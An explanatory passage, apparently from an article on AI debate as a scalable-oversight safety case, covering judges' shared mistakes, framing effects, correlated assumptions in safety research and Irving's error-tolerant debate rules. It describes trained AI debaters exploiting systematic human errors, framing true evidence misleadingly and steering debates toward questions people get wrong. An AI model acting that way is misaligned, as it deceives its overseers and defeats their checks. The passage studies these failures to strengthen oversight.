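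Even the imaginary process might not find the truth. According to the sketch, some truths may be knowable only through experience with many examples, and this is especially plausible for judgements about which AI research to pursue. A false claim might also survive if a term changes meaning between subclaims, which the 2025 protocol doesn't prevent. The sketch concludes that its argument is not strong with current techniques.

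### Mistakes that judges share

The safety case also depends on people judging the leaves well. Random mistakes should largely average out over training, but debaters can learn to exploit a mistake that people make consistently. In the earlier example where a quarter of the steps are false, ten clean checks raised the judge's belief to 95%. If the judge misses 30% of false steps at random, the same checks raise it to 87%. If every false step is a kind the judge always accepts, the belief should stay at 50% no matter how many steps they check.

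In *Automated Alignment is Harder Than You Think*, Bowkis, Buhl and colleagues (2026) expect this problem to grow when AI systems do safety research. Training that rewards human approval removes the errors that reviewers notice and leaves the ones they miss. People may also combine sound results badly. Suppose ten papers each double the odds that a new model is safe. A reader who starts at 50% and treats the papers as independent reaches 99.9%. But suppose all ten rely on one assumption and provide no evidence if it is wrong. If the reader still gives that assumption a 20% chance of being wrong after reading the papers, the figure is only about 90%. A reader who missed the shared assumption would underestimate the risk about a hundredfold, at 0.1% instead of 10%.

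*When Honesty is Not Enough in AI Debate* (2026) warns that even when a debater's evidence is true, its framing can affect how a judge interprets it. For example, a debater might say that a treatment worked for 95 patients or that it failed for five, depending on which answer it is defending.

Irving (2025), in *Dodging systematic human errors in scalable oversight*, suggests debate rules that allow for human error. Suppose people are wrong about at most 1% of questions, but nobody knows which ones. Bob may overrule people's answers to up to 1% of questions. If both debaters have unlimited computing power, Alice can win only with an argument that would still hold if any such 1% of the answers were wrong. Irving is less sure what would happen with realistic debaters.

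The 1% error rate also depends on which questions are counted. If people are wrong about 100 of 10,000 ordinary questions, trained debaters could steer every debate towards those 100. People would then be wrong about every leaf they judged, even though the 1% figure was correct for ordinary questions. Developers can see which questions come up in debates, but they would still have to assume an error rate for them.

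A commenter asked how anyone could measure this rate when nobody knows the right answers. Irving replied that teams of experts could spend much longer on some of the questions. Otherwise, developers could raise the allowance until the system stopped making useful progress, then lower it slightly. This gives the most protection that still lets the system do useful work, but it may not be enough to cover the mistakes people actually make.
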